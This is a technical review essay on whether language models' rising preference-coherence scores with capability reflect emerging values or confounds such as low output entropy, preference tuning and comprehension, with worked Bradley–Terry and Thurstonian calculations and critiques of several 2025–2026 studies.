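# Capability, low output entropy and comprehension as confounds in measures of language-model coherence

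## What do tests of model coherence record, and what rises with capability?

Researchers can ask a large language model, a program that continues text, which of two outcomes is better. If they repeat this over several hundred outcomes, the answers may or may not fit a single ranking, and a coherence measure scores how well they do. Since 2025, several groups have reported that these scores improve as models become larger and more capable, and some conclude that models are coming to have values. The improvement could also have more ordinary causes. Capable models may answer less randomly, their training may have narrowed what they output, or they may understand the question better. Each of these would be a confound, a factor that raises the score without increasing what the score is meant to measure.

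The argument comes largely from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Below, words like "choose" and "prefer" describe only a model's outputs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) adopts the same convention, treating a model as behaving as if its answers came from a preference ordering, whatever goes on inside it.

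### One question, from prompt to prediction

The procedure starts with a forced choice between two outcomes. The researchers put them into a fixed template as Option A and Option B, ask the model "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tell it to reply with only the letter. The outcomes range from trivial to grave and include the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, an asteroid devastating the Earth, and some AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. In a trivial pair, Option A might be the kayak and Option B a horse.

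The model does not output a letter directly. It computes a score for every possible next piece of text, and the software around it turns those scores into probabilities and draws one piece at random. Temperature is the setting that governs this step. If only the two letters are in play,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)/T)),

where s_A and s_B are the scores of the letters and T is the temperature. With a gap of 1 between the scores, "A" comes out 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero the higher-scoring letter comes out every time. Mazeika and colleagues sample at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities as they are, and they put each prompt to the model ten times.

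Asking a model the same question ten times, rather than once, shows how much its answer varies. Output entropy is the usual measure of this variation. For two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50–50, about 0.47 bits at 90–10, and zero if the answer never changes.

Next the researchers swap the options and ask ten more times, because many models have a position bias, a tendency to pick the first option, the second option or a particular letter regardless of content. Suppose the model picks the kayak seven times out of ten when it comes first and five times out of ten when it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives the kayak 12 wins out of 20, a probability of 0.6. A model that always answers "A" picks each option half the time, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference.

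The averaged probability becomes a line in a preference graph, joining the points for the two outcomes compared. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about twenty times each. By default, Mazeika and colleagues query 2N log₂ N pairs for N outcomes, or about 9,000 pairs and 180,000 answers per model. They start with random pairs, fit initial utilities, and then add pairs of outcomes that have similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. The sample therefore contains a disproportionate share of close calls, and a model's answers would probably be somewhat more clear-cut over all possible pairs.

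In decision theory, a set of choices amounts to a ranking if it satisfies completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires that for any two outcomes x and y, the chooser prefers x, prefers y, or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If both hold over a finite set of outcomes, one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the preferred outcome always has the higher number. At this stage, only the order of the numbers matters.

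Sampled answers never satisfy this exactly, so researchers fit a random utility model, in which each option has a score plus noise and the higher draw wins. The variant that Mazeika and colleagues use is Thurstonian, which means that the noise is Gaussian:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Here P(x ≻ y) is the probability of choosing x over y, μ is the mean utility of an outcome, and σ² is the variance of that utility from one draw to the next. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If x's mean utility is 1 higher than y's and both standard deviations are 1, x is chosen 76% of the time. Halving both standard deviations raises this to 92%, and so does doubling the gap between the means. The data determine only the ratio of the gap to the noise, so "stronger preferences" and "less noise"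 are equivalent within this model.

Finally, the researchers test the fitted utilities on pairs they left out of the fitting. For each pair, they check whether the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. The share of correct predictions is the held-out fit. This check ignores the strength of each choice, so a pair that came out 11 to 9 counts as much as one that came out 20 to 0.

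The cycle rate, a separate measure, requires no fitting. It is the share of sampled triples in which the model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. There are eight ways to settle three pairs, and two of them are cycles, so a chooser that settled each pair with a single coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

In a random utility model, cycles can only come from noise, because the means always form a ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. If every option has the same kind of noise, and x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, then x must beat z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly every combination of model and question set, the choices broke this rule by more than sampling error allows. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the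 executive over an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman over the athlete. The Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome could fit some of the milder violations, but no values of μ and σ produce a cycle of majorities like that one. A high held-out fit therefore means that a single ranking approximates the choices well, though more than one ranking may underlie them.

### The trend

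Mazeika and colleagues ran this procedure with 500 outcomes on 18 open and 5 proprietary chat models. The open models range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the proprietary ones include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects.

Coherence rises with capability on all three measures. Decisiveness, the average distance of the choice probabilities from 50–50, increases with MMLU score. The cycle rate falls steeply, to below 1% for the largest models. Held-out fit also improves, and its correlation with MMLU is about 0.76 in Mazeika and colleagues' conference version. That is a clear trend, although it leaves over 40% of the variance between models unexplained, and models from one family are hardly independent data points.

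The conference version also includes, as a baseline, a simulated chooser that answers "A" or "B" by coin toss. Its utilities predict 50.3% of held-out pairs, against 92.0% for GPT-4o. Its average confidence, meaning the share of answers that go to the leading option, is 58.7%, against 90.3% for GPT-4o. Twenty tosses usually leave one side a little ahead, and the expected share of the leading side is 58.8%, so the number of samples alone gives this measure a floor well above 50%. The logarithm of the cycle rate is −0.484 for the coin and −1.61 for GPT-4o. If the base is 10, these are rates of about 33% and 2.5%, and the coin's rate is somewhat higher than the 25% expected from simple counting.

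The trend has held in newer models, with some qualifications. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks that they then had to carry out. MMLU no longer separates many current models, so they measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests. On Quora-style questions, the log cycle rate fell with capability (r = −0.67) and decisiveness rose (r = 0.51). Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven recent models over religions, animals, countries and policies, and found a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944. Their smallest named model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 0.936, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 0.934. Held-out accuracy on outcomes like these may be too close to its ceiling to separate models.

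### The case for emerging values

*Utility Engineering* ends its abstract with the claim that "value systems have already emerged in AIs". In the body of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues write that they have established for the first time that language models have meaningful values "in a decision-theoretic sense", in contrast to an older view that AI systems' preferences are random and meaningless. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter for lay readers, *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, goes further and describes models as "optimizing for internally learned values".

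Besides the three curves, the researchers have some evidence from inside the models. They trained linear probes, which are simple weighted sums of a network's internal activations, to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the activations produced when the model processes that outcome alone. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the probe predicted choices little better than chance. For one with 70 billion, it predicted them nearly as well as the utilities the researchers had fitted freely. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ranking exists only in the statistician's fit, because the activations for the kayak are computed without any horse to compare it with. It is less certain what the probe has found, because a large model could well represent how desirable most people would think an outcome is, and a probe for that would succeed too.

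Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utilities were stable. They repeated the elicitation in seven languages, changed the capitalisation, punctuation, spacing and wording of the question, and added typing errors. They also replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2, and placed the question inside long software-engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions and barely changed with temperature, so they are not an accident of one prompt. The checks cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both fairly capable models, so they don't show how stability changes with capability.

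The utilities also predict results outside the forced choices. In models with higher MMLU scores, the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, is closer to the average utility of its prizes. In free-text answers to questions such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models name their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object to inferring that a model has values from how well a utility function fits its choices. They note that philosophers often consider such functions easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, and hold that the real test is whether the same values carry over to new cases. When *Incoherent Values?* made individual outcomes better or worse by degrees, coherence did not rise with capability. Part of the objection can be answered, because utility functions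 fit random choices very poorly, as the coin-tossing baseline shows. A good fit over 500 outcomes therefore rules out the view that the answers are arbitrary, but it does not show which of several non-arbitrary sources produced them.

### Decisiveness and entropy

Mazeika and colleagues treat rising decisiveness as a form of emerging completeness. This fits their own definition of completeness only loosely, because the definition allows indifference. A chooser that is indifferent between a kayak and a horse, and picks by coin toss, still satisfies completeness.

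Decisiveness requires both low output entropy and agreement between the two orders. For a single pair, the entropy of the averaged choice falls steadily as its probability moves away from 50–50, so decisiveness and that entropy determine each other. An average of 0.9 over both orders requires at least 0.8 in each, so a decisive model must have low output entropy under both orders. However, a model can have low output entropy without being decisive. For example, a model that always answers "A" has zero output entropy on every prompt, but its choices average to 50–50 across the two orders, which gives it zero decisiveness.

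High entropy also doesn't show that preferences are missing. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that evenly spread probabilities can come from uncertainty about which option is better or from the options being equally good, and that entropy cannot distinguish the two. A small model that splits 55–45 on most pairs might be confused or might have only mild preferences. Mazeika and colleagues offer decisiveness as a proxy but concede that decisive answers could still be "merely random arrangements", so they also measure cycles and held-out fit. But they compute both from the same sampled answers, so randomness can affect those measures too.

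### Rival explanations and their predictions

Suppose a small model and a large one had the same ranking behind their answers, but the small model's probabilities were closer to 50–50. If the small model chooses the kayak over the horse 55% of the time in either order, the horse will win a majority of twenty samples about one time in four. At 90%, this almost never happens. The small model would therefore show more cycles, and its utilities would predict held-out pairs less well, despite the identical ranking. If less randomness is the main cause of the trend, more capable models should score only slightly higher than less capable ones whose answers are equally random, and adding randomness to a capable model's answers should bring its scores down to the small model's level.

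Another possible explanation for the low entropy is that tuning narrows a model's answers. Developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant partly through preference tuning, in which they train it on human or AI judgements of which answers are better. This can cause mode collapse, a loss of variety in which most of the probability falls on a few answers. Wang and colleagues cite Jiang and others (2025), who argue that current tuning methods penalise diversity and reward consensus answers. If this explanation is right, coherence scores should rise sharply from a pretrained model to its tuned version of the same size, and the trend with capability should be weak among untuned models. We can't test this with the original data, because all 23 models are chat models. Wang and colleagues had no pretrained models either, and list this among their limitations.

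Better comprehension would make measured coherence rise with capability even if every model were tuned and sampled the same way. To answer consistently, a model has to parse both outcomes, keep track of which letter stands for which, and follow the format instruction. MMLU requires much the same skills, since a model has to read a question, compare the options and return a letter. A model that is weak in these skills will therefore both score low on the capability axis and make inconsistent choices. If comprehension explains the trend, the trend should be just as steep for questions that don't involve values, such as which of two cities has more people, and it should flatten once a comprehension check removes the pairs a model failed to understand.

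There is already a hint that position bias may explain part of the correlation between capability and cycles. Wang and colleagues calculate cycles from raw choices, so position bias contributes to them. When they left out the models with strong position bias, the correlation on the Quora-style questions weakened from −0.67 to −0.60, and by a rank-based measure it was no longer statistically significant. On a set of occupational tasks it shrank to −0.25 (p = 0.42). Only 13 or 14 models remained in these comparisons, so a real trend could easily have gone undetected. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever its source. That is a fair reason if the aim is to describe behaviour, but less persuasive if it is to find out whether the weaker models lack values or merely have trouble with the option letters.

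These explanations overlap. A model that understands an option will usually answer with more certainty, and tuning may improve comprehension as well as reduce variety. Settled values could also lower entropy, since a model that has them would give the same answer each time. Low entropy would then be a mediator, a factor through which values raise measured coherence, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The values explanation still makes its own predictions. At least some of the rise in coherence with capability should remain when models are equally random, the rise should be steeper for questions that involve values than for purely factual ones, and the ranking should extend to outcomes that weren't used to fit it.

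## How much coherence can low randomness produce on its own?

If a model's choices all come from one ranking plus noise, we can calculate how many cycles the noise will cause. The arithmetic is easiest in the Bradley–Terry model, which works like the Thurstonian model but has logistic noise. Each option i has a utility u_i, and

P(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j))).

The odds of choosing i over j are then e^(u_i − u_j), so odds multiply along the ranking. If the model chooses option 1 over option 2 at odds of 1.5 to 1, and option 2 over option 3 at the same odds, it chooses option 1 over option 3 at 2.25 to 1.

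### From noise to cycles

Suppose we ask about each pair among these three options once. The answers form a cycle if the model picks 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, or if it gives the reverse of all three answers. The two cases are equally likely in the Bradley–Terry model. Writing w_i for e^(u_i), each has probability w₁w₂w₃ / ((w₁ + w₂)(w₂ + w₃)(w₃ + w₁)). Therefore

P(cycle) = 2 × P(1 ≻ 2) × P(2 ≻ 3) × P(3 ≻ 1).

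With the odds above, this is 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.308, or about 22%. That is close to the 25% expected from coin tosses, even though the answers come from a perfectly consistent ranking. The table shows the effect of multiplying every utility gap by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. We calculated the figures for this example, and they do not come from any of the studies.

| Utility gaps multiplied by | Chance of choosing the better of two neighbours | Cycles, one answer per pair | Accuracy ceiling, one answer per pair | Cycles, majority of 20 answers | Accuracy ceiling, majority of 20 answers |
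|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 22% | 63% | 5.9% | 86% |
| 2 | 69% | 16% | 74% | 0.2% | 97% |
| 5 | 88% | 2.7% | 92% | almost none | almost 100% |

Gaussian noise gives similar results. If choices between neighbours again split 60–40, the cycle rate is 22%, and multiplying the gaps by 5 reduces it to 1.5%.

Lowering the temperature has exactly this effect on a Bradley–Terry chooser. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses such a model for choices between investment portfolios, and temperature enters it only as a divisor of the difference in utility. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore moves a model from the first row of the table to the second, and lowering it to 0.2 moves it to the third. Few people would say that changing this setting improves the model's values. The fitted ranking should also stay the same, and it did in the temperature checks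 of Mazeika and colleagues, with correlations above 0.99.

### The ceiling on held-out accuracy

Held-out fit also depends on sharpness, even if we know the utilities perfectly. The best possible prediction for a pair is the option that the model chooses more often. If the model chooses one option with probability p, a new answer will match this prediction with probability max(p, 1 − p). The average of max(p, 1 − p) over the held-out pairs is therefore a ceiling on accuracy. In the example, this ceiling rises from 63% to 92% when we multiply the gaps by 5. Someone who saw only these two numbers might conclude that the second model's preferences were much better organised.

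Taking the majority of repeated answers has a similar effect to widening the utility gaps. If a model chooses the better option 60% of the time, that option will win a majority of twenty answers about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. Multiplying the utility gap by about 3.6 would make the model choose the better option equally often in a single answer. This is why the cycle rate in the first row falls from 22% to 5.9% when we ask about each pair twenty times. Cycle rates from studies with different numbers of samples per pair are therefore not directly comparable.

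Using the same number of samples for every model does not solve the problem, because taking the majority answer magnifies differences in sharpness. Doubling the gaps lowers the single-answer cycle rate from 22% to 16%, but it lowers the majority cycle rate about thirtyfold, from 5.9% to 0.2%. Mazeika and colleagues score held-out accuracy on majority winners, so the last column is the closest guide to their measure. A modest difference in randomness between a small and a large model could therefore look like a very large difference in coherence.

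Published averages make it hard to tell how close a model is to its ceiling. GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% could mean that it splits every pair about 90–10. A majority of twenty answers would then almost always identify the preferred option, so the ceiling would be close to 100%, and GPT-4o's held-out accuracy of 92.0% would leave about 8% of pairs that no single ranking explains. Or GPT-4o might be certain about four pairs in five and choose at random on the fifth. Its average confidence would then be about 92% and its ceiling only 90%, so its held-out accuracy would already be about as high as possible. We would need the distribution of choice probabilities to tell which case is closer to the truth.

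### Noise of other kinds

So far the example has used only three closely spaced options. A long list usually includes options that are far apart, and noise rarely reverses those. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, prove that if the utility gap between neighbours is equal and stays fixed as options are added, the expected cycle rate falls in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of options. In one simulation with 30 options, choices between neighbours split about 57–43, which is noisier than the first row of the table, but the consistency score implies that only about 4% of triples are cycles. A model that is quite random between close options can therefore still have a low cycle rate if the list has a wide spread, such as one that runs from receiving $10 to an asteroid impact.

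Some randomness remains however wide the utility gaps are, for example if a model answers from its ranking most of the time and picks at random otherwise. Chawla and colleagues include a term for this in their choice model, because language models often refuse difficult comparisons or state that they are picking at random. If a fifth of all answers are random, the model will pick the better option at most 90% of the time. Even with enormous utility gaps, about 9% of triples would then be cycles if we asked about each pair once. Asking about each pair twenty times and taking the majority answer would remove nearly all of these cycles.

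The calculation also assumes that the majorities themselves form a ranking, but sometimes they don't, as in GPT-OSS 20B's choices about the runaway car. If a model chooses option 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, each 60% of the time, single answers to the three pairs form a cycle 28% of the time. This pattern can arise when several rankings mix in one model. Cutting the temperature to a fifth raises each 60% to 88%, and the answers then form a cycle 69% of the time. Lower randomness makes this model look less coherent because noise was hiding the inconsistency. So lower randomness can explain a downward trend in cycles only if most of the majorities already agree with a ranking.

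### A fixed answer to every pair

Low entropy is not enough for coherence. Suppose a program stores one fixed answer for each of the 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, and each answer was chosen by a single coin toss. The program gives the same answer every time, whichever outcome is listed first, so its output entropy is zero and its decisiveness is at the maximum. But about a quarter of its triples are cycles. With over 20 million triples, the rate would almost certainly lie between 24.9% and 25.1%. Utilities fitted to some of the answers would predict the rest no better than chance.

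Statisticians have long used this as a reference point. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency dates from 1940, and Pokharel and colleagues apply it to language models. It is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. For long lists it is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the cycle rate, so an arbitrary table scores about zero. Its score is slightly higher for short lists. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018), a paper on evaluating classifiers, gives an expected value of 0.1 for 30 items with randomly directed comparisons.

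Determinism can therefore only reveal an order that already exists. In the Bradley–Terry model, two options with equal utility stay at 50–50 at every temperature, because temperature only rescales the difference between their utilities, which is zero. If something other than utility breaks these ties, such as an accident of wording, the resulting choices are like those in the coin-filled table.

How much this matters for the trend depends on where the cycle rate starts. A fall from 25% to 1% requires some order in the more capable model's answers, because without one the rate would stay near 25% however little randomness the model had. But a fall from 5% to 1% may only require less randomness, since the weaker model could already have had the same ranking. With three equally spaced options and one answer per pair, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.64 is enough, which is the same as multiplying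 the gaps between the options by about 1.6.

A weak model that starts near 25% is harder to interpret. It may have no ranking, or it may have one that noise almost completely hides. If it chooses the better of two neighbours 52% of the time, we would need about 1,700 answers per pair, rather than the usual twenty, for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Reading the probabilities directly from the model avoids this problem, where the developer allows it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses these probabilities to test whether a model favours the better of two portfolios. The model passes if it is more likely to choose the better portfolio, by any margin.

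### Repeatable answers and consistent answers

Pokharel and colleagues make the same distinction for anyone who wants to use a language model to rank people for scarce help. They separate consistency within one run of comparisons from agreement between runs, and describe two simple procedures that each have only one of these properties. The first reports the same comparisons in every run, but those comparisons contain cycles. The second draws a new random ranking at the start of each run and answers every question from it, so it never produces a cycle, but the rankings from different runs are unrelated.

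The second procedure would produce no cycles, but it can't explain the results of Mazeika and colleagues. They asked each question separately, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers and couldn't keep to a ranking it had made up for the occasion. Any order in the answers must come from something that persists between prompts. This supports the view that the trend is more than an artefact, although what persists could be knowledge of what people generally want.

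Pokharel and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on records of people seeking housing and of emergency patients. They sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which removes most of the randomness. The Qwen model's final rankings agreed best between runs on all four datasets, but its comparisons within a run were the least consistent on three of them. The Llama model had the most consistent comparisons. Agreement between final rankings is only an indirect measure of randomness, since it also depends on how many comparisons go into each ranking. The two people in each comparison also appeared in random order, so some of Qwen's cycles may come from position bias. Still, the results show that a model can produce more repeatable rankings without producing fewer cycles.

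They also found that the cycle rate stayed about the same as they included more people, and concluded that the models' errors do not behave like Bradley–Terry noise, which would make the rate fall. This inference seems doubtful because they varied the number of people by drawing random subsets from a fixed pool, and a random triple from a random subset is also a random triple from the pool. The expected cycle rate would therefore stay constant for any kind of noise. The 1/n² result applies instead when a longer list also covers a wider range of utilities. The violations Chawla and colleagues found are better evidence against a single ranking with noise.

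### Coherence by fixed rule

Consistently ordered answers may still have little to do with values. A program that always picks the outcome whose description comes first alphabetically would score perfectly on every measure. It would have no cycles, no randomness and full decisiveness, and its "utilities", each description's alphabetical position, would predict every held-out pair.

Real models sometimes use rules of this kind. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes 60 comparisons between bundles of items where the question does not give enough information to determine which bundle is better. The correct response is to say so, but Claude-4.5-Sonnet and a model called OSS-120B never did, at temperature 0 or 1. They instead applied a lexicographic rule, which decides a comparison by the first point of difference. A coherence measure would reward this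 rule because it is deterministic, even though giving a firm answer to these questions is a mistake.

An alphabetical rule would fail some of the checks in *Utility Engineering*. Translating the outcomes into Arabic or Korean changes their alphabetical order, yet GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages. Rules about content are much harder to exclude, because a rule such as "pick whichever outcome helps more people" would give the same answers after translation, rewording or relabeling. At some point a rule like that is what we mean by a value. A coherence score can't be used to locate that point, because it measures only whether the answers follow an order, not what the order is based on.

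### Coherence by not committing

The usual cycle count requires three strict preferences, so a chooser that declares every pair a tie has no cycles. This loophole disappears if we require ties to be consistent too. If x and y are tied, and y and z are tied, then x and z should be tied, so a strict preference between them is an inconsistency. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends Kendall and Babington Smith's method to include ties in this way. With four options and no ties, at most two of the four triples can be inconsistent, but when ties are allowed all four can be, for example if the chooser prefers x to y and z to w and calls every other pair equal.

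Cycle rates also depend on which triples are counted. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycle rates for language models that judge such answers: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It classes some triples as "not testable" because the first two judgements already rule out a cycle. If the rates leave out all such triples, a coin-tosser would produce cycles in half of the remaining ones, so the 25% reference point would not apply.

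In a forced choice, a model can't declare a tie, but always giving the same letter has the same effect once the results are averaged over both orders. If the cycle count ignores the resulting 50–50 splits, the model has no cycles. If a coin flip breaks them, about 25% of triples form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". They interpret this as indifference and report that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because removing a meaningless bias towards one letter would also improve the fit.

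### Vacuous coherence in logical reasoning

The clearest study of non-commitment tests logic rather than preferences. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) gave language models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion follows and, separately, whether its negation follows. For example, given that all mammals are warm-blooded, that no reptiles are, and that a gecko is a reptile, the model has to say whether it follows that a gecko is a mammal, and then whether it follows that a gecko is not a mammal. The model must answer YES or NO each time. They read the probability of YES directly from the model, so sampling does not affect the results.

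Call the two probabilities p(φ) and p(¬φ), where φ is the conclusion and ¬φ its negation. A consistent reasoner should not answer YES to both, so the size of the violation is

v = max(0, p(φ) + p(¬φ) − 1).

Mohammad and Hasan call the sum c = p(φ) + p(¬φ) the commitment score. The violation is then v = max(0, c − 1), so a model can avoid every violation by keeping its commitment at or below 1. Their theorem on vacuous coherence covers the extreme case, in which a model gives both questions the same probability α, with α no more than 1/2. The model's commitment is 2α, and since 2α − 1 can't be positive, it has no violations whatever the premises are. It also never reaches a verdict under any decision threshold above 1/2. The theorem holds regardless of the model's size or ability to reason.

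The main experiment used 204 questions from FOLIO, a set of logic problems with verified answers, and four small models: TinyLlama-1.1B, Phi-2, and the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The larger Qwen model appeared much more coherent than the smaller one, with an average violation of 0.025 compared with 0.166, but it also reached a verdict on far fewer questions (7.4% compared with 30.9%) and had a lower commitment score (0.115 compared with 0.674). Accuracy was similar, at 38.2% for the larger model and 40.2% for the smaller. TinyLlama, by contrast, reached a verdict on 79.4% of the questions and had some violation on every one of them.

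Mohammad and Hasan describe the larger Qwen model as abstaining or hedging, which is slightly misleading. The only permitted answers are YES and NO, so a commitment score of 0.115 means that the model gave NO a probability of about 94% on average, for both the conclusion and its negation. Its answers have low entropy, and they avoid contradiction because they are nearly always the same. Answering NO twice is correct for the 62 of the 204 questions where neither the conclusion nor its negation follows. It is wrong for the other 142, but the model gave that answer almost as often there, so it was not simply recognising the questions where neither follows.

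Two Llama models showed the same pattern. From 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, the average violation fell from 0.284 to 0.131 and the average commitment from 0.841 to 0.529, again with little change in accuracy. However, the smaller Llama's figures cannot all be right. It reportedly had a violation on 82.1% of the questions, and each violation requires a commitment above 1, so its average commitment would have to be at least 1.1, not 0.841. The larger Qwen model's figures are also inconsistent, because an average violation of 0.025 is too high if only 6.4% of questions had any violation and the largest was 0.245. These errors don't affect the theorem, but the evidence that larger models are more coherent because they commit less comes from only two pairs of small models, and some of the numbers are unreliable.

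The same explanation does not account for the trend in preferences. In Mazeika and colleagues' forced-choice tests, more capable models are more decisive and produce fewer cycles, and Wang and colleagues found the same on their Quora-style questions. If more capable models were avoiding cycles by refusing to commit, their choices would average closer to 50–50, which would make them less decisive.

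## Does preference tuning create an ordering or only remove variety?

Capable models are more decisive, meaning their choice probabilities are further from 50–50, and preference tuning is an obvious possible cause. Developers tune almost every model that the public uses, and tuned models give less varied answers. But the ranking behind those answers could be the only one the model had before tuning, one of several it had, or a new one it learned during tuning. Coherence scores can rise in all three cases.

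### Why tuning concentrates probability

Developers usually tune a model in two steps, supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt. One method first trains a reward model on these choices to score answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

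Nothing in the reward itself favours variety. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2. A model that only maximises expected reward will give answer 1 every time, because answer 2 earns less. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse, since the minority's opinion disappears.

To limit the effect, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the distribution that does best under this penalty:

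π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y and R(y) is its reward. If the reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60–40 split among raters corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A model that starts at 50–50 ends at 60–40 if β = 1, which matches the raters. If β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives answer 1 about 98% of the time.

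Researchers disagree about how well the penalty protects against mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every option keeps some probability if it had some at the start, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds that the reward objective causes the collapse and that the penalty only works against it. The example fits both claims. At β = 0.1, answer 2 keeps a 1.7% probability, but it would be missing from a batch of twenty samples about 71% of the time.

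Raters' biases can narrow the range of answers further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typicality bias in human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text to novel alternatives. Suppose this bias adds α × ln π₀(y) to each answer's reward, which favors answers that are more probable under the starting model. Including this term in the formula raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β, which is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + α/β). With α = β, the temperature halves. Typicality bias alone would therefore make a model's answers more predictable without changing their order of probability.

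Some of the narrowing may come from the training algorithm rather than from raters' preferences. Park and others (2025) found that two common training algorithms lower entropy even when the rewards are random, because of how they limit the size of each update.

### Evidence that tuned models vary less

The early evidence concerned calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In 2022, Kadavath and others at Anthropic found that a tuned model was overconfident on multiple-choice questions, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. Two 2024 papers, one by Kirk and others and one by Padmakumar and He, reported that tuned models also write less varied text. The temperature result suggests that tuning had mostly concentrated probability on answers the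 model already favored, although it concerns questions with correct answers rather than preferences.

The best-known recent study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), took 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a product description, and sampled 50 responses per request from each of 25 models at temperature 1. It compared the responses with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The average similarity between a model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. At temperature 2, with a filter against very unlikely words, 61.2% of response pairs still scored above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82.

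These figures probably overstate the loss of variety. Random pairs are a weak comparison, because answers to unrelated requests share no topic or format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and found that 20–32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed this threshold two to three times as often, so an effect remains. Neither study collected human answers for comparison. We also can't tell from comparing finished models which stage of training narrowed their answers.

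In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) compared pretrained models with their tuned versions on eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They sampled 50 completions of each prompt at temperature 1. For every prompt, the tuned model's completions covered fewer topics, and its most common topic appeared more often.

The tuned model also seems to settle on a topic before it writes anything. When the researchers supplied an opening on another topic, its uncertainty about the rest of the answer rose. They also let Llama-3.1-70B answer freely, then replaced its stored activations for the prompt with those from a prompt about a specific topic, such as haggis. The model then wrongly attributed the start of its answer to someone else. They could produce this error for all eight prompts, which suggests that the model compares its answer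 with a plan formed while reading the prompt.

A model can have a fixed favourite without ranking the other options. For example, a model that always names pizza as its favourite food might still choose at random between lasagne and curry. Most pairs in a coherence test don't include the favourite, so a loss of variety in open-ended answers does not by itself explain consistent choices across hundreds of outcomes.

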